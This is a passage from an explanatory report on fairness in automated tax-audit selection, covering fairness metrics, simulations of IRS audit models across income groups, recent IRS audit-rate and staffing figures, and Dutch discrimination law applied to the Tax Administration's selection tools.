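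Much of this research followed a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk labels were about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable labels was bound to have unequal error rates.

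### The last return audited

Corbett-Davies and Goel regard most of the standards as poor measures of fairness, so they think these conflicts matter less than they seem to. They usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. Suppose an audit costs the taxpayer and the authority a total of c, and finding an error is worth b. Auditing a return that has a chance r of being wrong is worthwhile if r × b is at least c, so the cutoff is c / b. If an audit costs $400 and finding an error is worth $1,000, the cutoff is 40%.

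Under such a policy, the lowest-scoring return audited in A should be as likely to be wrong as the lowest-scoring return audited in B. If the return in A is less likely to be wrong, the authority is applying a lower threshold to A. The example passes this test because the lowest-scoring audited returns have a 40% chance of being wrong in both groups.

Records usually show averages, not what happens at the cutoff. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. For audits that means comparing precision, and in the example it would wrongly suggest that the authority uses a lower cutoff for group B. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from policing in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers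 have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with a chance of at least 10%, they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, although they apply the same rule to both.

The same records can even fit opposite explanations. Simoiu and colleagues describe a case in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could arise if police had a lower threshold for searching the first group, or if they had a lower threshold for searching the second. The researchers built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and each group's distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that simply comparing how often searches find contraband can mislead in practice. However, the model has to assume a mathematical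 shape for the distribution of risk.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) presents a more cautious test that is sometimes inconclusive. In simulations, it was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination, but it detected discrimination less often when the groups' underlying rates differed more. The test might therefore be inconclusive when misreporting rates differ by race, which is when a tax authority most needs an answer.

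Automated tax selection is easier to test than policing because the software records a score for each return. An authority could audit a sample of returns just above the cutoff and compare the results by group, without inferring the cutoff from averages. A system could pass this test and still be unfair. The district-based scores would pass, and so could a tool that looks only for wrongly claimed credits, since the test does not assess the selection objective.

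Elzayn and colleagues warn that measuring the yield per dollar of examiners' time could reward the IRS for avoiding people likely to contest an audit vigorously.

### Unequal errors and unequal costs

These standards count every wrong return as equally serious, so they can mislead when one group's errors are larger. Suppose the typical error is $500 in group A and $5,000 in group B. Equal detection rates then leave much more unpaid tax undetected in B, and equally reliable flags are worth ten times as much there. The argument for equal false positive rates still holds, because those rates concern only correct returns, which contain no errors.

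The IRS officials' standard suits this case better, if it means comparing people who underreported similar amounts. For a group j and an amount k, Elzayn and colleagues calculate the audit rate with Bayes' rule:

P(audit | k, j) = P(k | audit, j) × P(audit | j) / P(k | j)

Suppose a tax agency audits 3% of a group, and 10% of those audited underreported by $1,000 to $2,000, compared with 5% of the whole group. The audit rate for people who underreported by that amount is 10% × 3% / 5% = 6%. The 10% comes from ordinary audits and the 5% from random research audits.

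The arguments for equal audit rates and equal false positive rates assume that an audit burdens both groups similarly, which may not be true. Suppose a mistaken audit costs a person $600 in group A, where people rely on the refund for rent, and $300 in group B. With a 5% false positive rate in both groups, compliant people lose an average of $30 in A and $15 in B. To equalize the average loss, the authority would have to halve the false positive rate in A or make audits there less costly, for example by paying the refund while the case is open.

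The case for a single cutoff weakens too. If the total cost of an audit rises from $400 to $600 for people in A, the cutoff that balances costs and benefits rises to 60%, and the authority should not audit the 300 returns in A that score 40%. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this kind of reasoning, suggesting that a policymaker might set a different cutoff for detaining single parents because detaining them does more social harm. An authority could do the same without using race by considering whether an audit would freeze a large share of someone's income.

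### When the record of errors is biased

Every standard except equal audit rates depends on knowing which returns were wrong. Suppose 100 of the 400 compliant people audited in A never answer the audit letter, and the authority records their returns as wrong. If its other records are correct, it will calculate a precision of 79% in A instead of 71%, and a false positive rate of 3.8% instead of 5%. Compliant people in A will seem less likely to be audited than those in B, although their true risk is the same.

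The bias undermines each argument in a different way. Detection rates no longer cover only people who misreported, and false positive rates leave out some of the compliant people whom the audit hurt most. In precision and calibration, an unanswered letter counts as proof that the authority had good grounds. A test of the last return audited has the same problem, because nonresponse can make audits of group A look more productive at the cutoff.

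Criminal justice research has a similar problem, since many people who reoffend are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of getting caught differs by group, comparing error rates may be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel call mismeasured outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

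Random research audits reduce the problem, although they miss some evasion. Elzayn and colleagues don't expect the missed evasion to distort their comparison of EITC claimants much, because the audits' known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with the highest incomes. A tax authority without random audits would do better to publish audit rates by group than unreliable error rates, as long as it doesn't treat every difference in audit rates as proof of unfairness.

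### Measuring differences without asking about race

A tool that leaves out race or nationality can still produce unequal results, because other information can stand in for them, as it did in the IRS's audits and DUO's rule. Checking whether such a tool treats groups differently requires knowing or estimating which group people belong to.

The objection to collecting that information is that an authority could misuse it. The Dutch benefits department, for example, used nationality data in its risk model. European data protection law also restricts the collection of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Holstege and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may create an exception when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but that its relationship with data protection law remains uncertain.

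Researchers have measured group differences without giving the people who select cases a list of everyone's race or origin. In the US study of audits, only the Treasury economists handled taxpayers' names. In the Netherlands, the national statistics office calculated how many students in each combination of education, age and distance from their parents had a non-European migration background. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups smaller than ten.

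Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that needs no demographic data. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most, grouping students with similar characteristics. To guard against chance patterns, the researchers used 80% of the data to find the clusters and the rest to test them. For 2014 they found three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
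|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly far from parents, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational and near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The results are consistent with the known disparity, for which the Dutch government apologized in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. But the test was easy because the method grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO's rule used, so it was bound to find groups that the rule treated differently. Only the statistics on migration background could show who was in those groups. The method can suggest which groups to examine, but an authority still needs demographic information to learn which people a tool affects.

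*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, reports that evidence from tools in everyday use is still limited. The audit uses five years of real decisions to examine disparities across the whole recruitment process. Tax authorities need the same approach, because equal scores across groups do not guarantee equal audit rates if examiners later choose among the flagged returns.

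### Using protected data to correct a tool

An agency can measure differences between groups without its tool using race to select returns. But some researchers argue that tools should sometimes use protected characteristics, because ignoring them can make predictions less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and courts that rely on it may detain lower-risk women while releasing higher-risk men. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women.

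A similar case could arise in tax. Suppose a father's name missing from the birth records is a good sign of a false claim in group B, but in group A it usually means only that the records are incomplete. A model that uses each person's group could give the missing name less weight in group A, so that fewer fathers there are audited by mistake.

This remedy works only if the authority has measured the errors accurately. If unanswered letters in A count as proof of misreporting, a model that uses group membership will learn to raise everyone's score in A, including compliant people's. The remedy also means that two people who file identical returns could be treated differently because of their race or nationality. Many people regard this as unfair even when it improves accuracy, and the law may forbid it.

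An authority can avoid that by using protected data only to design and test the tool. It could compare several models and choose one that finds as many errors with smaller differences between groups, as Elzayn and colleagues did when they removed six features from their simulated model. It could also look for better records for the group in which the tool makes more mistakes. Programmers can instead train the model to produce equal rates, but the rates may not be equal among the small share of returns that the authority can afford to audit, as Black and colleagues found with income groups. The authority therefore has to check the final list of audits as well as the model's predictions.

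## Fairness between richer and poorer taxpayers

Horizontal equity means treating taxpayers in like circumstances alike. If two cleaners each earn $20,000 and make the same mistake on their returns, they should face the same chance of an audit. Vertical equity means taking proper account of differences between taxpayers, above all in income, such as when deciding how often to audit the cleaners compared with a surgeon who earns $400,000. Equal detection rates and the other standards for comparing groups mostly express horizontal equity. Black and colleagues found that research on fair algorithms had barely considered vertical equity, although it is central to tax policy.

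Even under horizontal equity, people can disagree about which taxpayers are in similar circumstances. The IRS could defend its higher audit rate for EITC claimants by pointing out that their claims are often wrong. A claimant with a correct return could reply that she earns the same as her neighbor and has made no more mistakes than the neighbor has.

### What vertical equity could require

What counts as "proper account" is a value judgment, so an authority has to choose a benchmark before it can check its audits against one. Black and colleagues consider three:

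- Audit rates rise with income, or at least never fall. An audit costs time and money, and the same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one.
- Audit rates follow misreporting, so a group that gets its returns wrong more often faces more audits.
- Audit rates follow unpaid tax. The authority audits the returns with the most unpaid tax, whoever filed them.

Suppose a tax authority can audit 300 people from two groups of 10,000. In the low-income group, 20% of returns are wrong, typically by $500. In the high-income group, 40% are wrong, typically by $10,000. If the authority set audit rates in proportion to misreporting rates, it would do 100 audits in the low-income group and 200 in the high-income group. If it aimed to find the most unpaid tax, it would do all 300 in the high-income group. A rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises would allow either result, as well as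 an even split of 150 each.

In the United States, all three benchmarks imply that the highest earners should be audited at the highest rates, because they underreport most often and by the largest average amounts. The IRS's audits followed none of the benchmarks. In 2014, it audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group with an income up to $1 million, except people with incomes close to $1 million. After 2010, people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 faced higher audit rates than every higher tenth of the income distribution.

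Black and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use a full cost-benefit analysis to derive audit rates that rise with income. Such an analysis would have to include the burden audits place on taxpayers, how much evasion they deter, and whether tax rates or penalties could serve the same purpose. Someone who thinks tax rates alone should account for differences in income could reject rising audit rates as a goal and still want the IRS to look for the most unpaid tax.

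### Likelihood, amount and yield

Whether a tax authority audits a poorer or a richer taxpayer can depend entirely on what its screening tool measures. In an invented example, return A comes from someone with a low income and return B from someone with a high one.

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 60% | 30% |
| Size of the error | $500 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the audit to the authority | $50 | $1,500 |
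| Expected unpaid tax | $300 | $6,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax per dollar of cost | $6 | $4 |

Taxpayer A has a 60% chance of having underpaid by $500, and taxpayer B has a 30% chance of having underpaid by $20,000. A tool that selects the taxpayer most likely to have made an error picks A. One that predicts the amount of unpaid tax picks B, because the expected amount is $6,000 for B and $300 for A. If the authority then divides the expected amount by the cost of the audit, it selects A again when B's audit costs more than 20 times as much as A's.

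Ranking returns by yield also affects how many compliant people get a letter. With $1,500 to spend, the authority could audit one return like B and expect $6,000, or audit 30 returns like A and expect $9,000. Choosing the 30 audits for their higher yield would mean auditing about 12 people whose returns were correct.

### The simulations by Black and colleagues

Black and colleagues tested these choices on about 71,900 random research audits from 2010 to 2014. They built their models on three-quarters of the data, tested them on the rest, and scaled the results to the whole population. In most simulations, each model selected 0.644% of returns for audit, or about 1.1 million a year. They compared the models with a hypothetical perfect tool that always picks the returns that understate tax by the largest amounts.

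| How the tool selects returns | Unpaid tax found | Share of audits that fall on compliant people | Examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of unpaid tax | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |
| Chance of an error, simple linear model | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Chance of an error, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Chance of an error, gradient boosting | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
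| Random forest trained for equal audit rates | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| Random forest trained for equal detection | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| Random forest trained for equal detection and equal risk for compliant people | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
| Random forest, audit rates never fall with income | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | $0.10 billion |
| Amount of unpaid tax, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
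| Amount of unpaid tax, gradient boosting | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |

As before, a taxpayer counts as compliant if the return understated the tax by no more than $200.

### More accurate models and middle incomes

The simple model in the table is a weighted score, much like those the IRS has historically used. Random forests and gradient boosting are more flexible models that combine many decision trees. Both were far better at avoiding compliant taxpayers, but they found less unpaid tax. The random forest selected almost all of its returns from the lower-middle and middle of the income range and none from the top 20%, while the simple model's audit rates rose roughly with income.

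This happened even though high earners misreport more often, because a model can give some middle-income returns a higher chance of error. Suppose 40% of high-income returns are wrong, but the model cannot distinguish them from the correct ones, so it gives each a 40% chance of error. Only 20% of middle-income returns are wrong, but the model detects a pattern in a few of them that signals an error 95% of the time. If the authority can audit only a small share of returns, it will audit only those with that pattern. Black and colleagues therefore see a case for collecting more information about high incomes, for example from offshore financial institutions, as well as for changing the model.

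The simple model's results suggest that models of its kind, including the IRS's historical prediction method, tend to select high earners for audit. If so, that method probably did not cause the high audit rate among the lowest earners in 2014. Black and colleagues point to other policy and modeling choices. The search for wrongly claimed credits is an obvious candidate. They could not test this directly because they did not have the IRS's actual models.

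### Fairness constraints on income groups

If high earners misreport more often, a tool that detects the same share of wrong returns in every income group should audit high earners more. Black and colleagues therefore trained the random forest to meet several fairness standards across ten income groups. Requiring it to detect the same share of wrong returns in each group cut the unpaid tax it found by 77%. When compliant people in each group also had to face the same risk of audit, the reduction was 83%, and the share of audits that fell on compliant people nearly quadrupled. These versions moved some audits away from low and middle earners but still chose too few returns from the highest earners.

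Requiring equal audit rates reduced revenue by only a tenth, but the rates were still unequal among the few returns the model selected for audit.

The researchers then required that audit rates never fall as income rises, and applied this rule to the final list of audits. This reduced revenue by only $50 million. The result barely met the benchmark, because the audit rate was the same for every tenth of the income distribution from the fourth upward. The rule therefore did little to direct audits toward the people who owed most.

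### Predicting the amount of unpaid tax

Black and colleagues switched the random forest from predicting whether a return contains an error (classification) to predicting how much tax it understates (regression). Audits then moved sharply toward high incomes, and the unpaid tax they found more than tripled, from $3.05 billion to $10.22 billion. Audit rates by income came close to those of the perfect tool, although that tool would have chosen only 23% of the returns the random forest selected.

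The change greatly increased mistaken audits. At 1.125 million audits a year, the classification model would audit about 39,000 compliant people, the simple model about 144,000 and the regression model about 262,000. An authority that wants to spare poorer people may therefore have to accept more mistaken audits in total. That might still do less harm, because a mistaken audit is less likely to leave a high earner unable to pay the rent. But anyone who judges models only by the share of flags that are mistaken would choose the classification model, a random forest that ignores the richest fifth.

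If people learn that the tax authority looks only for large underpayments, those who might cheat a little have less to fear. Black and colleagues left this effect on deterrence for later research.

### Return per audit dollar

In the earlier experiments, each model could select the same number of audits, whatever their cost. In the last experiment, Black and colleagues instead capped the total cost of each model's audits at $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time for audits in an average year. They calculated the cost of an audit from examiners' recorded hours and pay. Audits of taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

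When the models ranked returns by predicted yield per dollar of audit cost, nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes. This was true even of the regression model, which had favored auditing high earners when cost was ignored. The pattern resembled the IRS's actual audits in 2014.

| Tool, with $125 million to spend | Unpaid tax found, ranked by yield per dollar | Compliant people | Unpaid tax found, ranked without regard to cost | Compliant people |
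|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | $18.8 billion | 33% | $2.3 billion | 22% |
| Random forest, chance of an error | $19.0 billion | 29% | $3.7 billion | 4% |
| Random forest, amount of unpaid tax | $21.1 billion | 35% | $2.2 billion | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge | $41.0 billion | 0% | $12.0 billion | 0% |

Much of the extra revenue comes from doing more audits. The perfect tool could find $29.4 billion by auditing the 1.1 million returns with the most unpaid tax, but it would have to audit more people to reach $41 billion. With the imperfect models, about a third of the audits would fall on people who had filed correctly, most of them with low incomes.

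The revenue figure in this experiment is probably too high, because Black and colleagues took their figures for unpaid tax from thorough research audits and their figures for audit costs from ordinary audits, many of which the IRS did by mail.

### The case for cheap audits

There is also evidence from real audits, not just the simulation, that auditing low earners by mail is efficient. GAO found in 2022 that audits of the lowest-income taxpayers, particularly EITC claimants, produced more recommended tax per hour than audits of any group except the highest earners. According to The Tax Adviser, the hourly figure for fiscal year 2021 was more than $2,000 for incomes under $25,000, nearly $4,000 for incomes of $5 million to $10 million, and $5,320 for incomes over $10 million. The groups between $25,000 and $5 million all had lower figures than the lowest earners. IRS officials explained that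 EITC audits take little time and that audits of people with low incomes more often change the tax due. The IRS also avoids having to recover money when it stops a wrong payment in advance.

These figures leave out what the audit costs the taxpayer. An audit by mail can be cheap for the authority partly because the taxpayer does most of the work. Return A costs the authority $50 to audit, but suppose it also costs the taxpayer $200 in lost work and late fees, while the taxpayer who filed return B pays an accountant $2,000. The expected unpaid tax is then $1.20 per dollar of total cost for A and $1.71 for B, so B becomes the better choice.

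Default audits also cost the IRS little, because they take examiners little time, and they count as successes. If the IRS had to reach people before refusing their claims, each audit would cost more and fewer audits would lead to changes.

Recommended tax overstates the return from auditing the richest people, because they contest much of it. IRS figures for fiscal year 2025 show that taxpayers with incomes of $10 million or more disputed $745 million of the $1.13 billion in tax that examiners recommended, or 66%. For people with incomes under $25,000, the share was less than 2%. Most audited people with low incomes never reply, however, so the low share doesn't mean that they agreed.

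Which model finds more unpaid tax also depends on the budget. When Black and colleagues ranked returns without regard to cost, the model that predicts amounts found only $2.2 billion with a $125 million budget, less than the $3.7 billion found by the random forest that predicts errors. With $500 million, it could find $10.2 billion. Compared with the random forest's full set of audits, it would find about $17 more in unpaid tax for each extra dollar spent on examiners. A poorly funded agency may therefore have good reason to audit low earners, even if the government as a whole would gain by paying for more expensive audits.

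### Revenue from auditing high earners

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. These figures include the extra tax that people pay in later years because of the audit.

In the 2023 version of the study, Boning and colleagues explain how they calculated these figures. They used IRS records of staff time and revenue at each step of an audit, and added management, buildings, technology and other overheads. The time auditors spend directly on cases made up only 20% of the full cost. They then compared the full cost with the tax the audits initially brought in.

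| Income group | Average full cost of an audit | Initial revenue per dollar, average audit | Initial revenue per dollar, additional audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

The researchers estimate that an additional audit yields more per dollar spent than the average audit, because about 27% of the cost is fixed and would not rise if the IRS did more audits. This assumes that the extra audits would find as much tax as the existing ones. To test that, they looked at tax years 2010 to 2014, when audit rates fell by 40%. If the IRS had cut its least productive audits, revenue per hour should have risen. It stayed about the same, so restoring those audits would probably bring in similar amounts.

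The researchers used random audits to measure the effect on later tax payments. Audited people paid more tax over the following 14 years, and the present value of the increase was 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. Including this increase raises the return on each dollar spent auditing the bottom half from $1.31 to about $5.50. For people between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the total return is nearly $13. The effect was similar at different income levels, but the data were too sparse for a precise estimate for the top 1%. If the same multiple applies there, a dollar spent auditing the top 0.1% would return $36.

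An earlier study suggested that audits don't raise later payments among the top fifth of earners. Boning and colleagues attribute that result to a flaw in the study's method. People with unusually high incomes in one year tend to have lower incomes afterward, and the method counted this fall as an effect of the audit.

The study also uses an IRS survey to estimate the burden on taxpayers. It defines this burden as the amount people would pay to avoid an audit, including the tax itself, per dollar of net revenue. The burden is $1.40 for the bottom half of earners and $1.13 for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Audits of high earners therefore do less harm per dollar of revenue, even before giving extra weight to losses that fall on poorer people.

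This evidence weakens the efficiency case for auditing low earners but does not refute it. Boning and colleagues studied in-person audits, while the IRS audits most low earners by mail, which costs a fraction of the $5,218 in the table. Their estimates are also of little use for judging how much a family loses when a mail audit freezes its refund. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare mail audits of low earners with in-person audits of high earners, counting overheads, later tax payments and taxpayers' costs for both.

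### Audit rates by income

The mismatch that Black and colleagues found in data from 2010 to 2014 still existed in tax year 2021. Audit rates for tax year 2022 may still rise, because the IRS made these counts in September 2025 and could open more audits of those returns later.

| Reported income | Tax year 2015 | Tax year 2021 | Tax year 2022, to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
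| $25,000 to $50,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| $50,000 to $200,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 5.2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| $10 million or more | 9.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| EITC claimants | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

For tax year 2021, people with incomes under $25,000 were more than twice as likely to be audited as those with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000. EITC claimants were slightly more likely to be audited than people with incomes between $500,000 and $1 million. However, rates rose steeply at the very top. The table leaves out returns with no positive income, which had an audit rate of 1.8%, because some come from businesses with losses and don't fit into a ranking by income.

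The government has tried to influence these rates with simple targets. In 2020 the Treasury directed the IRS to audit at least 8% of returns with incomes of $10 million or more, according to GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2024). The rate was 8.9% for tax year 2020 but fell below the target the following year. After Congress gave the IRS extra money in 2022, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told the agency not to use it to raise audit rates above historical levels for people with incomes below $400,000. This limit protects someone earning $390,000 as much as someone earning $20,000, and it doesn't require lower rates for either. TIGTA's *High-Income Individual Examinations Increased in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that the IRS had still not settled the definitions of key terms or a method for complying.

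The extra money led to more audits of high earners for a time. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which describes a later TIGTA report, reports about 35,000 new audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal year 2023 and 58,000 in 2024. This increase probably explains why audit rates for incomes above $200,000 were mostly higher for tax year 2022 than for 2021.

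### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell to about 43,000 in fiscal year 2025. New audits of everyone else fell from about 329,000 to 264,000. TIGTA puts the overall decline at 30% and the decline above $400,000 at 27%, but the rounded counts imply an overall decline of about 21%. On either set of figures, the mix of audits by income changed little. The division that audits small businesses and self-employed people stopped opening new cases from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September, because it didn't know what resources it would have.

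The number of IRS employees in auditing and tax collection fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 by January 10, 2026. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that about 33% of revenue agents and 32% of tax examiners left between January 2025 and January 2026. Revenue agents handle the most complex in-person audits, so their departure most affects audits of high earners. Losses were less even between 2010 and 2019, when the number of examiners who do audits by mail fell by 15% and the number who do in-person audits fell by 25% to 40%.

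Audit rates for individuals don't show the whole effect on wealthy people, who may earn much of their income through partnerships. A partnership passes its profits to its owners, who pay the tax on them. The IRS started 6,709 partnership audits in fiscal year 2023 but only 1,589 in 2025. TIGTA attributes the decline to the job cuts, a reorganization, staff moves and training delays.

Treasury officials gave Reuters a more favorable account, saying that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But most of that revenue is tax that people were already known to owe, and an audit can take years to bring in money. Audit revenue fell 35% in fiscal year 2025, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

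The IRS now has less money for expensive audits. TIGTA's *Snapshot* (2026) reports that Congress had cut the extra funding further, to $26 billion, by March 2026, and that the agency had used up the enforcement portion by the end of 2025. The IRS expects to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal year 2026, 29% less than the year before. Audits by mail were already producing a larger share of the tax that examiners proposed. The amount from mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, while the amount from in-person audits had fallen by $5 billion in two years.

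## When selecting someone is itself discrimination

Discrimination law mainly concerns characteristics such as race, nationality, sex, age and disability. If one of these influences whom a tax authority checks, the selection itself can be unlawful, even if the check is short and ends without a correction. The law seldom forbids checking cleaners more often than surgeons, though doing so may be bad policy.

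### Direct and indirect discrimination

In European equality law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A selection tool does this if it raises the risk score of every taxpayer with Bulgarian nationality. The rule discriminates directly even if the official who wrote it has nothing against Bulgarians and only wants to catch fraud, because it raises their scores on the basis of nationality.

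Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the authority can't justify the rule. Suppose a tax authority checks every return with a large deduction for medical costs. The rule doesn't mention disability, but it will select disabled people far more often than others.

A proxy is information that stands in for a characteristic the tool doesn't use. If most residents of a few postcodes have a migration background, a rule that selects those postcodes also selects by origin, perhaps without its designers noticing. If they chose the postcodes because of the residents' origin, the discrimination may count as direct. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian power company had hung electricity meters out of reach only in a mainly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination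 if the residents' ethnic origin was the reason for it.

An objective justification is a documented, relevant and proportionate reason for treating people differently. In the medical example, the tax authority's aim of collecting the right amount of tax is legitimate, but it must also show that large medical deductions are often wrong, that no less burdensome rule would find about as many errors, and that the burden is reasonable. It would struggle to justify asking a man with a permanent illness for the same proof every year if one doctor's letter could be enough.

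Many equality statutes allow this general defense only for indirect discrimination. The European Court of Human Rights can accept treating people differently by nationality alone, but only for very weighty reasons. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, applies one broad test to automated selection. If a tool distinguishes between people and the Tax Administration can't justify the distinction objectively, the processing is discriminatory and unlawful.

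### Employer data and general experience

In March 2025, specialists at the Dutch Tax Administration gave the data protection authority several examples of reasons they thought might justify selecting a return. The authority responded in its letter of August 2025, in which it also rejected "general experience" as a basis for selection rules.

| Reason for selecting a return | Data protection authority's view |
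|---|---|
| It differs from an employer's or bank's data | Normally justifiable |
| It differs from the partner's return or a verified return from an earlier year | Probably justifiable |
| An amount exceeds a set threshold | Justifiable if statistical analysis shows a higher risk |
| A specialist team should handle it | Too vague to be enough |
| Officials' general experience | Not a demonstrable justification |

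Selecting a taxpayer because her return does not match her employer's data is easy to defend, since the reason lies in the return itself. If an employer reports paying a woman €31,000 and she reports €24,000, at least one of the figures needs explaining. The rule applies to every employee in the same way, whatever their background. She can respond with a payslip, and the tax authority can count how often such mismatches turn out to be errors.

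Experience is harder to check, and it can mislead an honest official. In an invented example, an inspector checked 200 returns from market traders from one immigrant community and 50 from other traders. She found errors in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The error rate is 40% in both, but she remembers four times as many bad returns from the immigrant traders. If she turns that impression into a selection rule, colleagues will check even more of those traders, find more errors among them and conclude that she was right.

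An inspector's hunch can still be a good starting point. She may have noticed a real pattern that no analyst has looked for, and a random sample of traders' returns would show whether it holds. The data protection authority objects to using the hunch as a selection rule without testing it first.

Using outside data can also be unfair if the data is less complete for one group. The birth records the IRS uses were missing the father's Social Security number more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. A missing number is much weaker evidence than a contradiction between two figures, so a rule that treats them alike would need a separate justification.

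### The Dutch survey of selection tools

The same letter reports a survey that the data protection authority began in March 2025. The Tax Administration was using more than 100 selection tools, nearly three-quarters of them in the divisions for individuals and for small and medium-sized businesses. The oldest dated from 1994 or 1995, and the administration didn't know the starting year of more than 15% of the tools. Only a few had used machine learning to set or weight their criteria.

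The administration also stated where each tool's selection criteria had come from:

| Origin of the criteria | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| General experience | 40% |
| "Scientific or legal" grounds | Nearly 30% |
| Statistical analysis | Under 10% |
| Other | Just over 10% |
| Not recorded | Nearly 15% |

For more than half the tools, the criteria rested on experience or had no recorded basis. The categories are rough, because some divisions seem to have described an expert team's judgment as "experience" and others as "scientific or legal" grounds. Some tools in the first row may therefore have a better basis than the label suggests, and some in the second row may have a worse one.

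More than 20% of the tools used protected characteristics such as age, marital status, sex or nationality, and more than 15% used criminal records or especially sensitive data, such as health information. But a tool may need some of this data to apply tax law correctly, because the law sets age limits and allows deductions for medical costs.

European data protection law usually requires a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before an authority uses this kind of profiling. The Tax Administration had done one for under 10% of the tools. It had done none for more than 80%, and either had no plans to do one or didn't know of any. It had tested very few tools for bias and had not assessed any tool's effect on human rights.

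These figures don't show how many tools discriminated, because the data protection authority reviewed the administration's own answers and did not measure whom each tool selected. But by law the administration should be able to justify its rules, and for most of its tools it could not produce the evidence.

### What the data protection authority demands

Under the letter, the Tax Administration must justify every selection criterion separately and record the reason. It can rely on validated statistics, scientific research, or the law itself, for example when a rule applies a legal limit. It must watch for criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics. It must also be able to show that its profiling finds more violations than random checks alone would.

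That comparison is easy to pass. If 10% of randomly chosen returns are wrong, a rule passes when 12% of the returns it selects are wrong, even though 88 of every 100 people it selects have filed correctly. The rule could still fail the proportionality test, especially if most of those 88 people belong to one minority.

Even well-founded criteria can produce unequal results when they are combined or when the population changes. The data protection authority therefore wants regular reviews to check whether the original reasons for the criteria still hold, taking account of complaints, objections and warnings from staff. It also recommends selecting some returns at random, in addition to those the tool selects, to see whether the tool picks too many people from a particular group.

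Suppose examiners check 2,000 random returns and find errors in 240 (these figures are invented). People without Dutch nationality filed 200 of the 2,000 returns and 30 of those with errors, so they make up 10% of taxpayers and 12.5% of those with errors. If the tool flags 1,000 returns and 300 are theirs, they account for 30% of the flags. More frequent errors can't explain a difference that large. The authority would then have to examine the size of the errors and each rule to explain the rest.

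The data protection authority acknowledges that a random sample reveals only some of the risks. A group that makes up 0.5% of taxpayers would have about ten people in this sample, too few for a reliable comparison. The Tax Administration also has data on taxpayers' nationality but not their ethnic origin, so it may need additional sensitive data to test for some kinds of discrimination.

In August 2026, the data protection authority accepted the use of sensitive data for bias tests in exceptional cases, according to *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026), a government progress report to parliament. The data must be strictly necessary for detecting bias, and the administration must protect taxpayers' rights and weigh the use of the data separately for each tool.

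### The repair plan

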